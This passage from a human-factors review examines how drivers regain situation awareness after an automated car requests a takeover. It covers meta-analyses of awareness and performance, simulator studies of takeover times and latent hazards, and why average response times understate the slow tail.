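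Awareness is also a weak predictor of an individual driver's score. If performance scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, a driver whose awareness is better than that of 84 per cent of drivers has an expected score of 52.6. The standard deviation around that prediction is still 9.7. A car maker whose fleet performs a million takeovers might value such a small shift, but it does little to predict whether a particular driver is about to make the right choice.

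The correlations also varied widely. Bakdash and colleagues estimated that an individual correlation could plausibly fall between −0.15 and 0.60. With the formula above, the 58 drivers would become 45 at the low end and about 70 at the high end, so better-informed people might do slightly worse in some settings. The researchers concluded that awareness is, on average, a weak predictor of performance, that improving it may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories may need revision.

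*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, the 2026 meta-analysis in the journal *Ergonomics*, sounds more favourable. It covers 87 studies published from 2000 to 2024 and finds a "moderately" positive association between awareness and performance. Only some of its 265 effect sizes (measures of how strongly two things are related) concern performance; others concern seven factors that may influence awareness. The disagreement may be mostly about wording, since Bakdash and colleagues called a correlation of 0.29 medium in their critique of Endsley's averaging, and 0.26 is not much lower.

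### Does awareness matter less, or are the measures poor?

These numbers may mean that awareness matters less than its advocates suppose. Even these averages may be too high because of unreported results. The Delft study also offers some support for the view that awareness matters less, since participants who were better at judging the number or positions of cars were no more likely to decide correctly, with correlations close to zero.

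The other possible explanation is that researchers measure awareness badly and pool tasks that have little in common. An unreliable test makes a real correlation look weaker than it is. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports a study of nursing students in which the internal consistency of SAGAT, meaning how well its questions agreed with one another, ranged from 0.373 to 0.723 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. If these figures applied to all the measures in the 2021 meta-analysis, the correlation would rise from 0.26 to between 0.31 and 0.43, and the 58 drivers in 100 would rise to between 60 and 64. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single study and treats all inconsistency as error, although a driver may know a lot about the cars ahead and nothing about those behind. Correcting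 for errors in measuring performance would raise the correlation further.

Collecting more data per person also makes the link easier to detect. Lu and colleagues describe a 1997 driving experiment by Gugerty in which people rebuilt traffic scenes over 80 trials each, enough to average out much of the luck. Those who rebuilt the scenes more accurately were better at detecting both hazards and blocking cars, and at avoiding crashes, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.53. These are higher than the meta-analysis averages but leave most of the variation in performance unexplained.

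Questions may also miss knowledge that people use without being able to recall it. *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (De Winter, Eisma and colleagues, 2018) compared where people looked with what was happening in the task at the time, and this comparison predicted performance. *Measuring Situation Awareness* also describes studies in which gaze was related to performance but did not correlate with direct measures of awareness. Those direct measures were only weakly related to performance.

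The variety of tasks probably matters as well. In the 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed for their critique, about 71 per cent of the variation among correlations reflected real differences rather than chance, and the correlations varied about twice as much between papers as within them. Performance can also mean several things within one task. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) divides it into reaction time, takeover quality as judged by drivers, and takeover quality as recorded by instruments. A driver who waits to check the mirror may score worse on reaction time but better on quality, so knowing more could appear to help or harm performance depending on which score the researcher picks.

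What the person knows also matters. In the Delft study, people who judged the other cars' speeds more accurately made more correct decisions, with a correlation of 0.43. This was one of three correlations and would not pass the strict significance threshold that Lu and colleagues used elsewhere, so the finding needs to be replicated. But it makes sense, because speed determines whether a gap will still be there when the driver reaches it.

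Knowing a fact can be necessary for a good decision even if it correlates only weakly with making one. Suppose 100 drivers have to choose a manoeuvre with another car alongside. Ninety know the car is there, and 45 of them choose well while the other 45 misjudge the gap. The ten who don't know all choose badly. In this group, knowing about the car is necessary for choosing well, but the correlation between the two is only 0.30 because 45 of the 55 bad choices come from drivers who knew. Bakdash and colleagues are right that a general awareness score is a poor guide to how someone will perform, but their result does not show that a driver can safely do without the facts a decision depends on.

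Poor measures and mixed tasks probably explain part of the gap between theory and data, but the corrected figures don't suggest that the true link is strong. A better test would change what people know and see whether their decisions change. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) comes close. It tested an interface meant to help drivers notice when the automation fails without raising an alarm (a silent failure). The interface was linked to more successful takeovers mainly through higher awareness, with no significant direct effect. However, the study measured awareness with SART, and a successful takeover may have raised the drivers' ratings. An experimenter could avoid this by showing the speed of the car behind to a randomly chosen half of the drivers and counting how many in each half pull out in front of it.

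## Why does a person who steps in need time to understand the situation?

After a takeover request, a driver has to stop doing the other task, find the relevant parts of the scene, remember them, judge how fast other cars are going, work out the reason for the request and predict what other drivers will do. Some of these steps overlap, but most depend on an earlier one. For example, a driver has to find the car behind before judging its speed. Displaying that car's speed would take care of only one of the steps.

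### From the phone to the road

A driver can put down a phone in a second or so, but tends to keep thinking about the half-written message for longer, which takes attention away from the road.

The driver then has to search the scene, because people see sharply only in a patch about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length. Outside that patch, people notice movement and large shapes, so a flashing arrow sign will attract the driver's gaze, but the driver has to look straight at it to see which lane it closes. The eyes jump from point to point about three times a second and take in almost nothing during each jump. In the eight seconds at the roadworks, the driver's eyes can therefore stop about 24 times, and some of those stops are on the phone and the dashboard.

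While looking in the mirror, the driver has to remember where the cones were. Working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment, can hold only about four separate objects. Experienced drivers can fit more in by grouping, so that five cars nose to tail become one queue. What the driver remembers also goes out of date, since two seconds after the driver looks away from the mirror, the faster car is 12 metres closer.

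Speed takes longer to judge than position because it is visible only as change over time. A car 40 metres behind that gains six metres every second looks about 8 per cent larger after half a second, which is easy to miss in a mirror. After two seconds it looks 43 per cent larger. A driver who looks twice, a couple of seconds apart, can therefore notice an approach that one short glance would miss, provided they remember how large the car looked the first time.

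The driver may still not know why the car requested a takeover. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to correct. For example, a car that steers against a slowly deflating tyre may feel normal to its driver until it hands over the steering. When it then pulls to one side, the driver has to work out whether the cause is the tyre or their own clumsy first movement of the wheel. Drivers who are out of practice will find this harder because they are less sure how the car should respond.

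Predicting what other people will do depends heavily on having watched them. A driver who has followed a van for a minute may know that it brakes late. According to Bainbridge, operators controlling an industrial plant by hand build up similar knowledge, remembering the predictions and decisions they have already made about the plant rather than raw readings. This takes time, so operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. Drivers also need time to build up this knowledge, although the 15 to 30 minute figure doesn't apply to them because traffic changes much faster than most industrial plants. Someone who has to act at once can use only the little they have had time to find out.

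### An equation for catching up

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Driver Situation Awareness in Automated Driving*, described this process with an equation. Awareness *S*, *t* seconds after the driver's attention returns to the road, is

*S*(*t*) = *A* × *k* × (1 − e^(−*B* × *k* × *t*)).

Here *k* is the greatest visual effort a person can make, divided by the effort needed to take in everything relevant. The effort needed rises with the amount of information in the scene and the distance the eyes have to move to collect it. Researchers estimate the constants *A* and *B* from data. Awareness rises fast at first and then levels off. In a busier scene *k* is smaller, so awareness rises more slowly and levels off at a lower point.

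The data came from 34 people aged 20 to 31 who watched animated motorway clips lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. Each clip showed four or six other cars, which viewers then placed from memory, as in the later Delft experiment with the stationary car. Lu and colleagues used the error in the number of cars as their measure of awareness. With six cars, the curve that fitted the average errors best was

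error = 0.072 + 0.1475 × e^(−0.328 × *t*).

After three seconds, e^(−0.328 × 3) is 0.374. Multiplying by 0.1475 gives 0.055, and adding 0.072 gives an error of 0.127, or about 13 per cent, which is an average miscount of about 0.8 cars out of six. The same calculation gives these values for other viewing times and for the separate four-car curve.

| Viewing time | Average miscount, six cars | Average miscount, four cars |
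|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 seconds | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 7 seconds | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 seconds | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In clips with six cars, the error that longer viewing can remove halves about every 2.1 seconds, compared with every 0.8 seconds in clips with four. Some error remains with six cars even after 20 seconds, perhaps because most people can't hold six separate cars in working memory.

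The curves follow the data well, but they are a weak test of the equation because each has three adjustable numbers and only six viewing times to match. The equation is more restrictive than the fitted curves, since it uses the same ratio *k* to set both how fast awareness rises and where it levels off. The four-car curve approaches its final level 2.5 times as fast as the six-car curve, so awareness should also level off 2.5 times as high. If awareness means one minus the error, it levels off at about 98 per cent with four cars and 93 per cent with six, a much smaller difference than the equation predicts. Another way of converting errors into awareness might fit better, but for now the data support the general shape of the curve more than the equation.

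Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model could predict the time budget drivers need, though they say it needs further verification. A model based on counting cars would probably set the budget too short, since people in the stationary-car experiment needed longer to judge speeds than to place the cars. The model also assumes that the scene's complexity stays constant, but on a real road another car may appear while the driver is still searching.

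### Why the hands and feet are ready first

A driver can grab the wheel while knowing hardly anything about the situation. The movement is the same whether a lane is closed or a sensor has failed, drivers have practised it for years, and the warning chime alone is enough to prompt it. In *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu (2020) cites experiments by Kathrin Zeeb and colleagues in which drivers reached for the wheel quickly while their awareness was still poor. Lu therefore distinguishes a change in who controls the car from a change in who monitors the road, since either can happen without the other.

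The two also came apart in a simulator study of 75 drivers at the University of Leeds. Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming Back into the Loop*, divided the drivers into five groups and varied what they could see while the car drove itself:

- two groups saw the road clearly, and one of them also had to repeat numbers aloud;
- one group saw the road through light grey fog;
- two groups had fog that hid the road completely, and one of them also answered quiz questions on the screen.

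The fog then cleared, and the drivers got an alert to check the road and intervene if necessary. In two of the six events, the car ahead braked hard three seconds later.

Drivers who had seen less took longer to switch off the automation, but they didn't start to avoid the car ahead any later. Starting to avoid the car too late predicted a collision, but a long takeover time did not. When drivers started to avoid the car seemed to depend on looming, the rapid growth of an object's image in the eye as the gap closes. The strength of this cue is roughly the closing speed divided by the gap. In the collisions, drivers started to react only after this value exceeded about 0.3 per second, when they had less than about 3.3 seconds before impact at the current closing speed.

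The drivers who had been in fog may have caught up with the others before the danger appeared. An earlier analysis of the same drivers found that the groups were looking in similar places within two seconds of the fog clearing, and the car ahead did not brake until three seconds after it cleared. That car was also directly in front of them, so they could tell from its growing image that they had to react and roughly how soon. A driver who is looking ahead gets no such cue from a car coming up in the next lane, so being ready to brake for the car in front shows little about being ready to change lanes.

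### Why watching the road is not enough

Watching the road while the car drives itself may not be enough to make a driver ready to take over. In the Leeds study, drivers who saw the road clearly throughout were no quicker to start avoiding the car ahead than the others.

Merat and Jamson (2009), in *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, compared supervising with driving directly. Each of their 39 drivers drove one stretch of simulated road and supervised the automation on another. While supervising, they had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals but had to oversee the car at all times. On both stretches the car ahead sometimes braked hard, always after at least three seconds of visible warning, such as traffic lights changing to amber. On average, the drivers braked 0.4 seconds after the car ahead when driving and 1.9 seconds after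 it when supervising.

Moving a foot back to the pedal would account for some of that delay. Many of the drivers also seem to have waited for an alarm, which sounded when the automation could no longer brake hard enough. Of the 39 drivers, 20 braked only after the alarm at the traffic lights, which were the easiest event to anticipate, and nearly all did so when a vehicle pulled out of a side road. Merat and Jamson read the delay as a sign of lower awareness, but some drivers may have seen the danger and trusted the alarm to sound when they needed to act.

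Bainbridge argued in 1983 that this job does not suit people. Citing laboratory experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. "Can't" is too strong, since people in such experiments mostly miss more signals as time passes rather than stop noticing them altogether. Declining attention probably doesn't fully explain the late braking, because the supervised stretch took only about 17 minutes at the set speed.

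Her other objection, which applies from the first minute, is that the designer automated the task because a machine does it better, but then asks a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the machine decides faster and uses more information than the person can, the person cannot check each decision in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A driver on a motorway, for example, cannot see that the car has misread the lane markings ahead until it starts to drift.

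People check less as they gain experience with a system. If a car deals correctly with 999 situations out of 1,000, a driver who checks every one finds a reason to step in only once. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to the term "complacency" applies here, because relying on a system that is usually right can be sensible most of the time. This reliance becomes dangerous when the driver can't tell the exception from the other 999 situations. In an experiment by Victor Riley, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing. De Winter and Stanton found that drivers reacted quickly to obvious events such as a pedestrian crossing, but often didn't react when the automation failed while their car was moving slowly.

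It's less clear how much drivers stop looking at the road. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the research on partial automation as mixed, with some studies finding that drivers look away much more often when it is on. But even a driver who keeps looking may not be thinking about what to do next.

### What more automation does to the person

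Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this difference in 1995. People made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends an answer using stored expert knowledge. The experiment compared five levels of automation. At the lowest level, people decided without help. At the next three, the program gave recommendations, acted if the person agreed, or acted unless the person objected. At the highest, it decided everything. The program then failed, and people had to decide for themselves.

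People took longer to decide after full automation and had lower situational awareness. They could still report the facts, but they understood less well what the facts meant for the task. People lost less awareness with the intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from working out answers to passively receiving them. This fits Bainbridge's description of the plant operator, who remembers the results of earlier decisions and so has little to remember if the machine made them all.

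Linda Onnasch and her colleagues combined this experiment with 17 others in a 2014 meta-analysis. They divided work into the steps of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as more extensive if it did more of any step or took over a later one. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether an outcome consistently rose or fell as automation increased.

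| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped while it worked but made recovery worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The analysis used ranks, so it doesn't show how large the differences were.

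The evidence on awareness is the weakest. Five of the 11 experiments found lower awareness with more automation, four found no difference and two found higher awareness. The average effect was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.049) and would not have been significant in the more common two-sided test. Onnasch and her colleagues also counted some mistakes, such as following bad advice, as signs of low awareness, which risks the circular reasoning Flach had warned about.

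In one analysis of several experiments, performance after a failure dropped most steeply when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The average correlation in that group was −0.90, but the results listed for each experiment suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so this figure could easily change. The paper's explanation is still plausible. People who choose actions themselves have to work out what the situation requires, and they tend to remember what they have worked out better than what they are told.

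One of the two exceptions on awareness complicates this explanation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) tested 30 people on a simulated control task. Their awareness was higher when the computer chose between the options, perhaps because they had more attention left for the situation. But when the automation failed, people recovered less well if it had also been carrying out the actions. A Level 3 car both chooses and carries out the actions, so its driver is involved in neither and usually stops watching as well.

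### Waking up and being startled

All these steps take longer for someone who has just woken up. People react, remember and decide less well than usual for a period after waking, which is called sleep inertia. It is usually worst in the first few minutes and tends to be stronger after deep sleep, which is more likely in a nap longer than about half an hour. People in this state may be able to move quickly before they can interpret what they see.

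In January 2011, an Air Canada first officer woke from a nap of about 75 minutes on a night flight over the Atlantic. He mistook Venus for an approaching aircraft. He then saw a real aircraft passing safely below, thought it was on a collision course, and pushed the nose down, injuring sixteen people. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that sleep inertia had probably contributed to his confusion.

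Startle can affect people who are fully awake. A sudden loud alarm makes a person blink and tense up within a fraction of a second. The reflex is brief, but it interrupts the person's thoughts, and clear thinking may take several more seconds to return.

Surprise happens when events contradict what a person believed was going on, and it can occur without a loud noise. The person then has to replace their explanation of events, which is harder than adding a fact to an explanation that still works. An unexpected alarm can cause both startle and surprise, as may have happened to the crew of Air France 447 when their autopilot disconnected. With a louder chime, the driver at the roadworks might put their hands back on the wheel sooner but have less of the eight seconds left for clear thinking.

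## How long does it take to understand the situation?

In experiments, drivers first steer, brake or press a button to take control about three seconds after a takeover request, on average. They usually need between 7 and 20 seconds from the request to know enough about their surroundings for the decision at hand, depending on what they have to know. It may take up to 40 seconds after the request for the car to move as steadily as it would if they had been driving all along.

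### The first control input

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Many studies tested several groups or conditions, so there were 520 average takeover times in total. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

Much of that range comes from how quickly people had to act. In one experiment, drivers braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. In another, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies and found the same pattern. Drivers with a time budget of three seconds took over after 1.14 seconds on average, and those with seven seconds took over after 3.04 seconds.

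Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from Heikki Summala's research on ordinary braking, between being able to react quickly and having a reason to. A driver with a minute to spare can finish reading a paragraph, move the seat forward and look in the mirrors before taking over. The figure of 2.72 seconds mostly describes hurried people, because 295 of the 520 averages came from urgent situations, where a crash was at most eight seconds away or the researchers had asked for the fastest possible reaction. Those averaged 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds when nothing was urgent.

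Holding a phone or tablet also added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time on average, while a task that occupied the eyes but left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. People taking over for the second time in an experiment were a second faster than the first time. They responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, though only a handful of studies made that comparison. These differences have little to do with understanding the road. A driver who puts down a tablet faster, or recognises the chime from last time, takes over sooner without knowing any more about the traffic.

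Eriksson and Stanton also ran their own experiment, with 26 people on a simulated motorway and no emergency. Participants read a newspaper or monitored the car until it asked them to take over. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Reading the newspaper made their responses slower and more variable.

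The slowest driver can't have been entirely surprised by the request to take over, since requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. But nobody had asked the drivers to rush, so the 25.7 seconds shows how long a person may take when taking over feels routine, as at a planned motorway exit, rather than how fast that driver could have done it. Eriksson and Stanton warned against using data from urgent situations to set the warning time for routine ones.

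### Where the cars are, and how fast they are going

The time a person takes to understand the situation is harder to measure because no visible event marks its end. One solution is to let people watch traffic for a fixed time and then test what they know. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) did this in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, and their experiment supplied the data for the catching-up equation in the previous section.

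The 34 participants, 29 of them men, came from an engineering university. Each watched 24 clips, in six lengths from 1 to 20 seconds, showing the view from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. The car travelled at 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h), and the picture included a rear-view mirror and two wing mirrors. The other cars kept to their lanes and never changed speed. The soundtrack was standard motorway noise unrelated to the traffic, so participants could not hear other cars approaching.

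When the clip ended, the screen went black for half a second. Participants then placed the cars on a map and marked their relative speeds, as in the stationary-car experiment, with no time limit.

Scoring such a map requires matching each placed car to a real one, but a car placed 30 metres ahead might stand for either of two real cars. A program therefore tried every possible pairing and kept the one with the smallest total distance. With six placed cars and six real ones, there are 720 possible pairings. The researchers then added up the errors in distance and speed across the pairs. They excluded the maps of two people who had kept track of the cars on their fingers.

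People took longer to understand some parts of the situation than others. They placed cars in the correct lane about as well after three seconds as after any longer time. Their counts of the cars stopped clearly improving after about seven seconds, and their judgements of the cars' distances after about 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the longest time tested.

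Some traffic scenes are easier than others, and that alone could have produced this pattern. To check, the researchers cut every scene to two lengths that ended at the same moment and showed each version to half the participants. The extra time itself helped, since the longer version gave smaller errors in speed in 23 of the 24 scenes, and in the number and distance of the cars in 20 or 21.

Lu and her co-authors think people first find the cars and then watch them long enough to see how they move. The eye-tracking data, which were usable for 21 of the participants, fit this explanation. Between two and four seconds into a clip, people divided their gaze about equally between the road and the mirrors. After seven seconds, they looked more at the road and glanced at the mirrors less often.

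The 20-second result for speed may apply only to small differences in speed, which are usually less dangerous than large ones. No car in the clips was more than 2.5 metres per second faster or slower than the participant's own, so the result does not show that a driver needs 20 seconds to notice a fast car. A car gaining 2.5 metres per second from 40 metres behind takes almost five seconds to grow as much in the mirror as the faster car in the motorway example does in two.

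In other ways the clips were too easy. Participants had no phone to put down or car to control, they knew the test was coming, and they were engineering students, who tend to have good spatial skills. Lu and colleagues think their results may underestimate the time drivers need. On the other hand, participants had to place every car, including several that a driver could safely ignore. The researchers declined to recommend a single time budget because the time people needed depended strongly on the traffic.

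People's own sense of readiness was not a very good guide to how long they needed either. In a small pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt they had seen enough to take over safely. They generally thought 12 seconds was enough, and the shortest time was three seconds. In the main experiment, participants who felt short of time did not make significantly worse maps than those who felt they had plenty.

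### Sixteen seconds before a motorway exit

In *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers’ Situation Awareness*, Tan and Zhang added a phone game and a decision about when to take over, neither of which the clips had. Their 30 participants played the game at home while a video showed an automated car approaching a motorway exit. A spoken takeover request came between 6 and 60 seconds before the exit. Participants pressed the spacebar when they felt able to take over, which froze the video, and then answered 12 questions about two cars ahead, their own speed and their turn signal.

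With 6 to 14 seconds of warning, people answered an average of 57 to 69 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 67 to 84 per cent with 16 to 60 seconds. Tan and Zhang conclude that awareness levels off with 16 to 30 seconds of warning, later than the 7 to 12 seconds in the Delft clips. They suggest that people needed longer because they had to leave the game they were playing, make sense of several things at once and then act.

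The figure of 16 seconds is uncertain. Scores peaked at 84 per cent at exactly 16 seconds, then fell. Each warning time also seems to have had its own road scene. In the 16-second scene, the car was already travelling at the exit's speed limit, so the questions about braking were easy to answer. In the 60-second scene, it was going 10 mph too fast. Some of the jump at 16 seconds may therefore come from the scene.

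Tan and Zhang also left out 35 attempts in which people missed the exit, because there was no longer any point in asking what they knew. Most of the people who ran out of time probably had short warnings, so the scores for short warnings may look better than they should.

After a full minute of warning, drivers scored 56 per cent on comprehension, lower than after a six-second warning, possibly in part because they pressed the spacebar early, when the cars ahead were still far from the exit. Allowing for the length of the warning, people knew slightly more for each second they waited. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report a similar pattern in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, their review of 100 papers. Takeovers go better when the time budget exceeds what the driver needs, but worse again when it is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may mistake a very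 early request for a false alarm.

### Dangers that have not appeared yet

A van parked just before a pedestrian crossing is a *latent hazard*, a danger that has not appeared yet but that an attentive person can predict from visible clues. An experienced driver looks at the front edge of the van, where someone might step out. Researchers can record this glance with an eye tracker. The glance is better evidence of understanding than most, because nothing at that spot attracts the eye and the driver looks there only after working out what the van might be hiding.

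Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, compared people taking over with people who had been driving throughout. In their simulator, the automated group did a task inside the car for more than a minute and was told not to look at the road. They then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. The drivers who had never given up control detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than the group given four seconds. According to Lu and colleagues, people taking over needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as the people who had been driving throughout.

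The experiment tested no times between six and eight seconds, so the true threshold could lie anywhere in that range. The comparison also sets a modest standard, since people who drive the whole time miss hazards too.

In a Dutch simulator experiment, drivers given two more seconds to take over looked at more of the hazards, but still fewer than half. Fifty people played a game on a tablet during an automated drive of about 45 minutes, and the car asked them to take over as they approached each of eight latent hazards. Half the participants had four seconds before they had to drive, and the other half had six. The four-second group looked at 29 per cent of the hazards and the six-second group at 47 per cent.

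Both experiments concern dangers ahead of the car, so drivers could do well without looking in the mirror. An eight-second time budget that is enough for a crossing may therefore not be enough for a lane change.

### Taking over before looking round

Two studies followed the same people during and after the takeover, so they show how much sooner people can take control than understand the situation.

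*Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath for the German insurers' accident research unit, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator without a motion platform. One group drove manually and got a warning when the automated cars would issue a takeover request. A second group supervised the automation, a third read newspaper articles on a tablet, and a fourth played Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to put down. The automated car travelled at 120 km/h and kept driving safely until the person switched off the automation. If the person did not do so within ten seconds, the car stopped.

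The published times are the points by which 90 per cent of the Tetris players had reacted:

- 3 to 4 seconds to look at the road;
- 6 to 7 seconds to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals;
- 7 to 8 seconds to switch off the automation;
- 12 to 15 seconds to look for the first time at a wing mirror and the speedometer.

Subtracting the time to press the lever from the time to check the mirror suggests that these drivers spent about five seconds in charge of a car without knowing what was beside it. The gap for any one driver could be larger or smaller, because the person who was slow to press the lever may not be the one who was slow to check the mirror. The drivers who had been steering all along also took a while to look at their mirrors and speedometer after the warning, and the Tetris players took up to five seconds longer. A late glance matters more after automation, though,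 because someone who has been driving probably looked in the mirror a minute ago, while someone who has been playing Tetris has no earlier look to rely on.

Kuehn and colleagues recommend a takeover period of more than eight seconds, in which the car covers about 267 metres. This fits the time they give for switching off the automation. If the driver also needs time to look in the mirror, the takeover period would have to be 12 to 15 seconds, or 400 to 500 metres.

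The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested 97 people in simulators at University College London and Loughborough University. Each person made eight short drives. In each, the car drove itself for two to four minutes while they watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a phone, read a magazine, solved a puzzle on paper, sipped water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing in particular. Then either roadworks appeared and they had to slow down, or a traffic jam cleared and they had to speed up. They had 30 seconds and were told to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so".

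Some drivers needed more than ten seconds to take over, which is the limit in the rules for the automated lane-keeping systems that motivated the study. Even putting the lid back on a pen could delay a driver. Some drivers were slow because they reacted late, and others because they carefully put everything away first. Takeover time alone doesn't distinguish the two groups, although the careful drivers were doing what a safety engineer would want.

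Phone users often took over quickly because they did not stop what they were doing first, and they continued with the film or game as they began to drive. Takeover times alone would therefore make phone use look harmless. Magazine readers also took over quickly, with fairly consistent times, but they put the magazine down first.

Participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request. They looked mostly at the road and the speedometer, and some looked at the car's display, perhaps for an explanation. This is partly reasonable, since both situations called for a change of speed but not of lane. Still, a driver who brakes for roadworks at 68 mph has good reason to know whether a lorry is close behind. The study relied on gaze, driving behaviour and self-ratings, and did not pause the drive to ask participants what they were aware of, so it does not show exactly what they knew about the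 traffic behind them.

### Steady control

A driver who has taken over and understands the scene may still steer badly for a while. After a long automated drive, the first corrections tend to be too large or too late, and the car wanders in its lane until the driver gets used to steering again. According to Lu and colleagues, simulator research by Merat and colleagues (2014) and an older study by Desmond and colleagues (1998) suggest that control may take up to 20 or even 40 seconds to settle completely, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres in 40 seconds.

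The UK study found that the different activities had no significant effect on how well people kept to their lane. This doesn't contradict the 40-second figure, because participants drove by hand for only 30 seconds each time, and comparing activities can't reveal a wobble that follows all of them. A wandering car is less worrying if it stays in its lane and nothing else happens, but it becomes a problem when the driver has to swerve or brake hard during those first seconds.

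The table collects the results for each clock, but the clocks don't all start at the same moment. For example, Lu and colleagues began timing when the viewer's eyes were already on the road, so a driver looking at a phone would need extra time to look up.

| Clock | Study | People and task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First control input | Zhang and colleagues | 4,556 people in 129 studies, nearly all in simulators | Averages of 0.69 to 19.79 s; 2.72 s overall |
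| First control input | Eriksson and Stanton | 26 drivers, newspaper or monitoring, no urgency | 1.9 to 25.7 s |
| First control input | Kuehn and colleagues | Tetris players among 60 simulator drivers | 90% had switched off the automation after 7 to 8 s |
| First control input | Department for Transport | 97 drivers, two simulators, six activities | Some took more than 10 s |
| Awareness | Lu and colleagues | 34 people placing cars on a map after clips of 1 to 20 s | Layout levelled off at 7 to 12 s; speed still improving at 20 s |
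| Awareness | Tan and Zhang | 30 people playing a phone game before a motorway exit | Scores levelled off with 16 to 30 s of warning |
| Awareness | Samuel and colleagues | Simulator drivers with their eyes off the road for over a minute | 8 s to match manual drivers on latent hazards |
| Awareness | Dutch experiment | 50 simulator drivers playing a tablet game | Looked at 29% of latent hazards with 4 s, 47% with 6 s |
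| Awareness | Kuehn and colleagues | Tetris players among 60 simulator drivers | 90% had checked mirror and speedometer after 12 to 15 s |
| Steady control | Merat and colleagues (2014) | Drivers resuming control in a simulator | Up to about 40 s |

### Why the average misleads

Most takeover times are clustered at the fast end, with a long tail of slower ones. Hardly anyone can take over within half a second, but there is no limit on how late a person can be. The slow responses pull the average above the median, the time by which half the drivers have responded. In 14 studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found that the average was about 12 per cent higher.

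That gap looks harmless, but it implies a long tail. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve, a lopsided shape that often fits reaction times, with an average of 2.72 seconds and a median 12 per cent lower down. The curve then gives these times:

| Share of drivers who have taken over | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 s |
| 90% | 4.5 s |
| 99% | 7.4 s |
| 99.9% | 10.7 s |

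In a million takeovers, about 6,600 drivers would take longer than the eight seconds available at the roadworks. A designer who knew the average and spread but assumed a symmetrical bell curve would predict only about 70, which is too low by a factor of about 90.

The real tail is probably longer. Among the Tetris players, it took 7 to 8 seconds rather than 4.5 for 90 per cent to switch off the automation. Conditions that raise the average time also tend to make times vary more, with a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the standard deviation in the pooled studies. Drivers who have fallen asleep follow a different distribution. Zhang and colleagues note that crashes may come from extremely rare delays, beyond the slowest one in 100,000, and that their analysis cannot establish which time budget is safe.

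Published averages also leave out people who never responded. Suppose nine of ten drivers in a simulator take over after three seconds, and one does nothing until the car hits the obstacle. That driver has no takeover time, so the study reports an average of three seconds, which excludes the driver who matters most for safety.

Estimates of when drivers first check their mirrors differ widely. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers with a time budget of five or seven seconds did so after about three seconds on average. The German figure of 12 to 15 seconds is the time by which 90 per cent of a very distracted group had done so. The tasks and the urgency differed, but much of the gap may come from comparing an average with a 90th percentile.

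Stanton told The Engineer that designers should accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median. Liang and colleagues agree, but they doubt that any fixed time budget can do this and would rather have the car adapt the budget to the driver. Covering the full range is harder for awareness than for takeover times, because almost nobody has measured how long the slowest drivers take to understand the situation. The awareness studies report averages or percentages for groups of a few dozen people, which are too small to show what the least aware driver in a thousand knows after eight seconds.

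### From the simulator to the road

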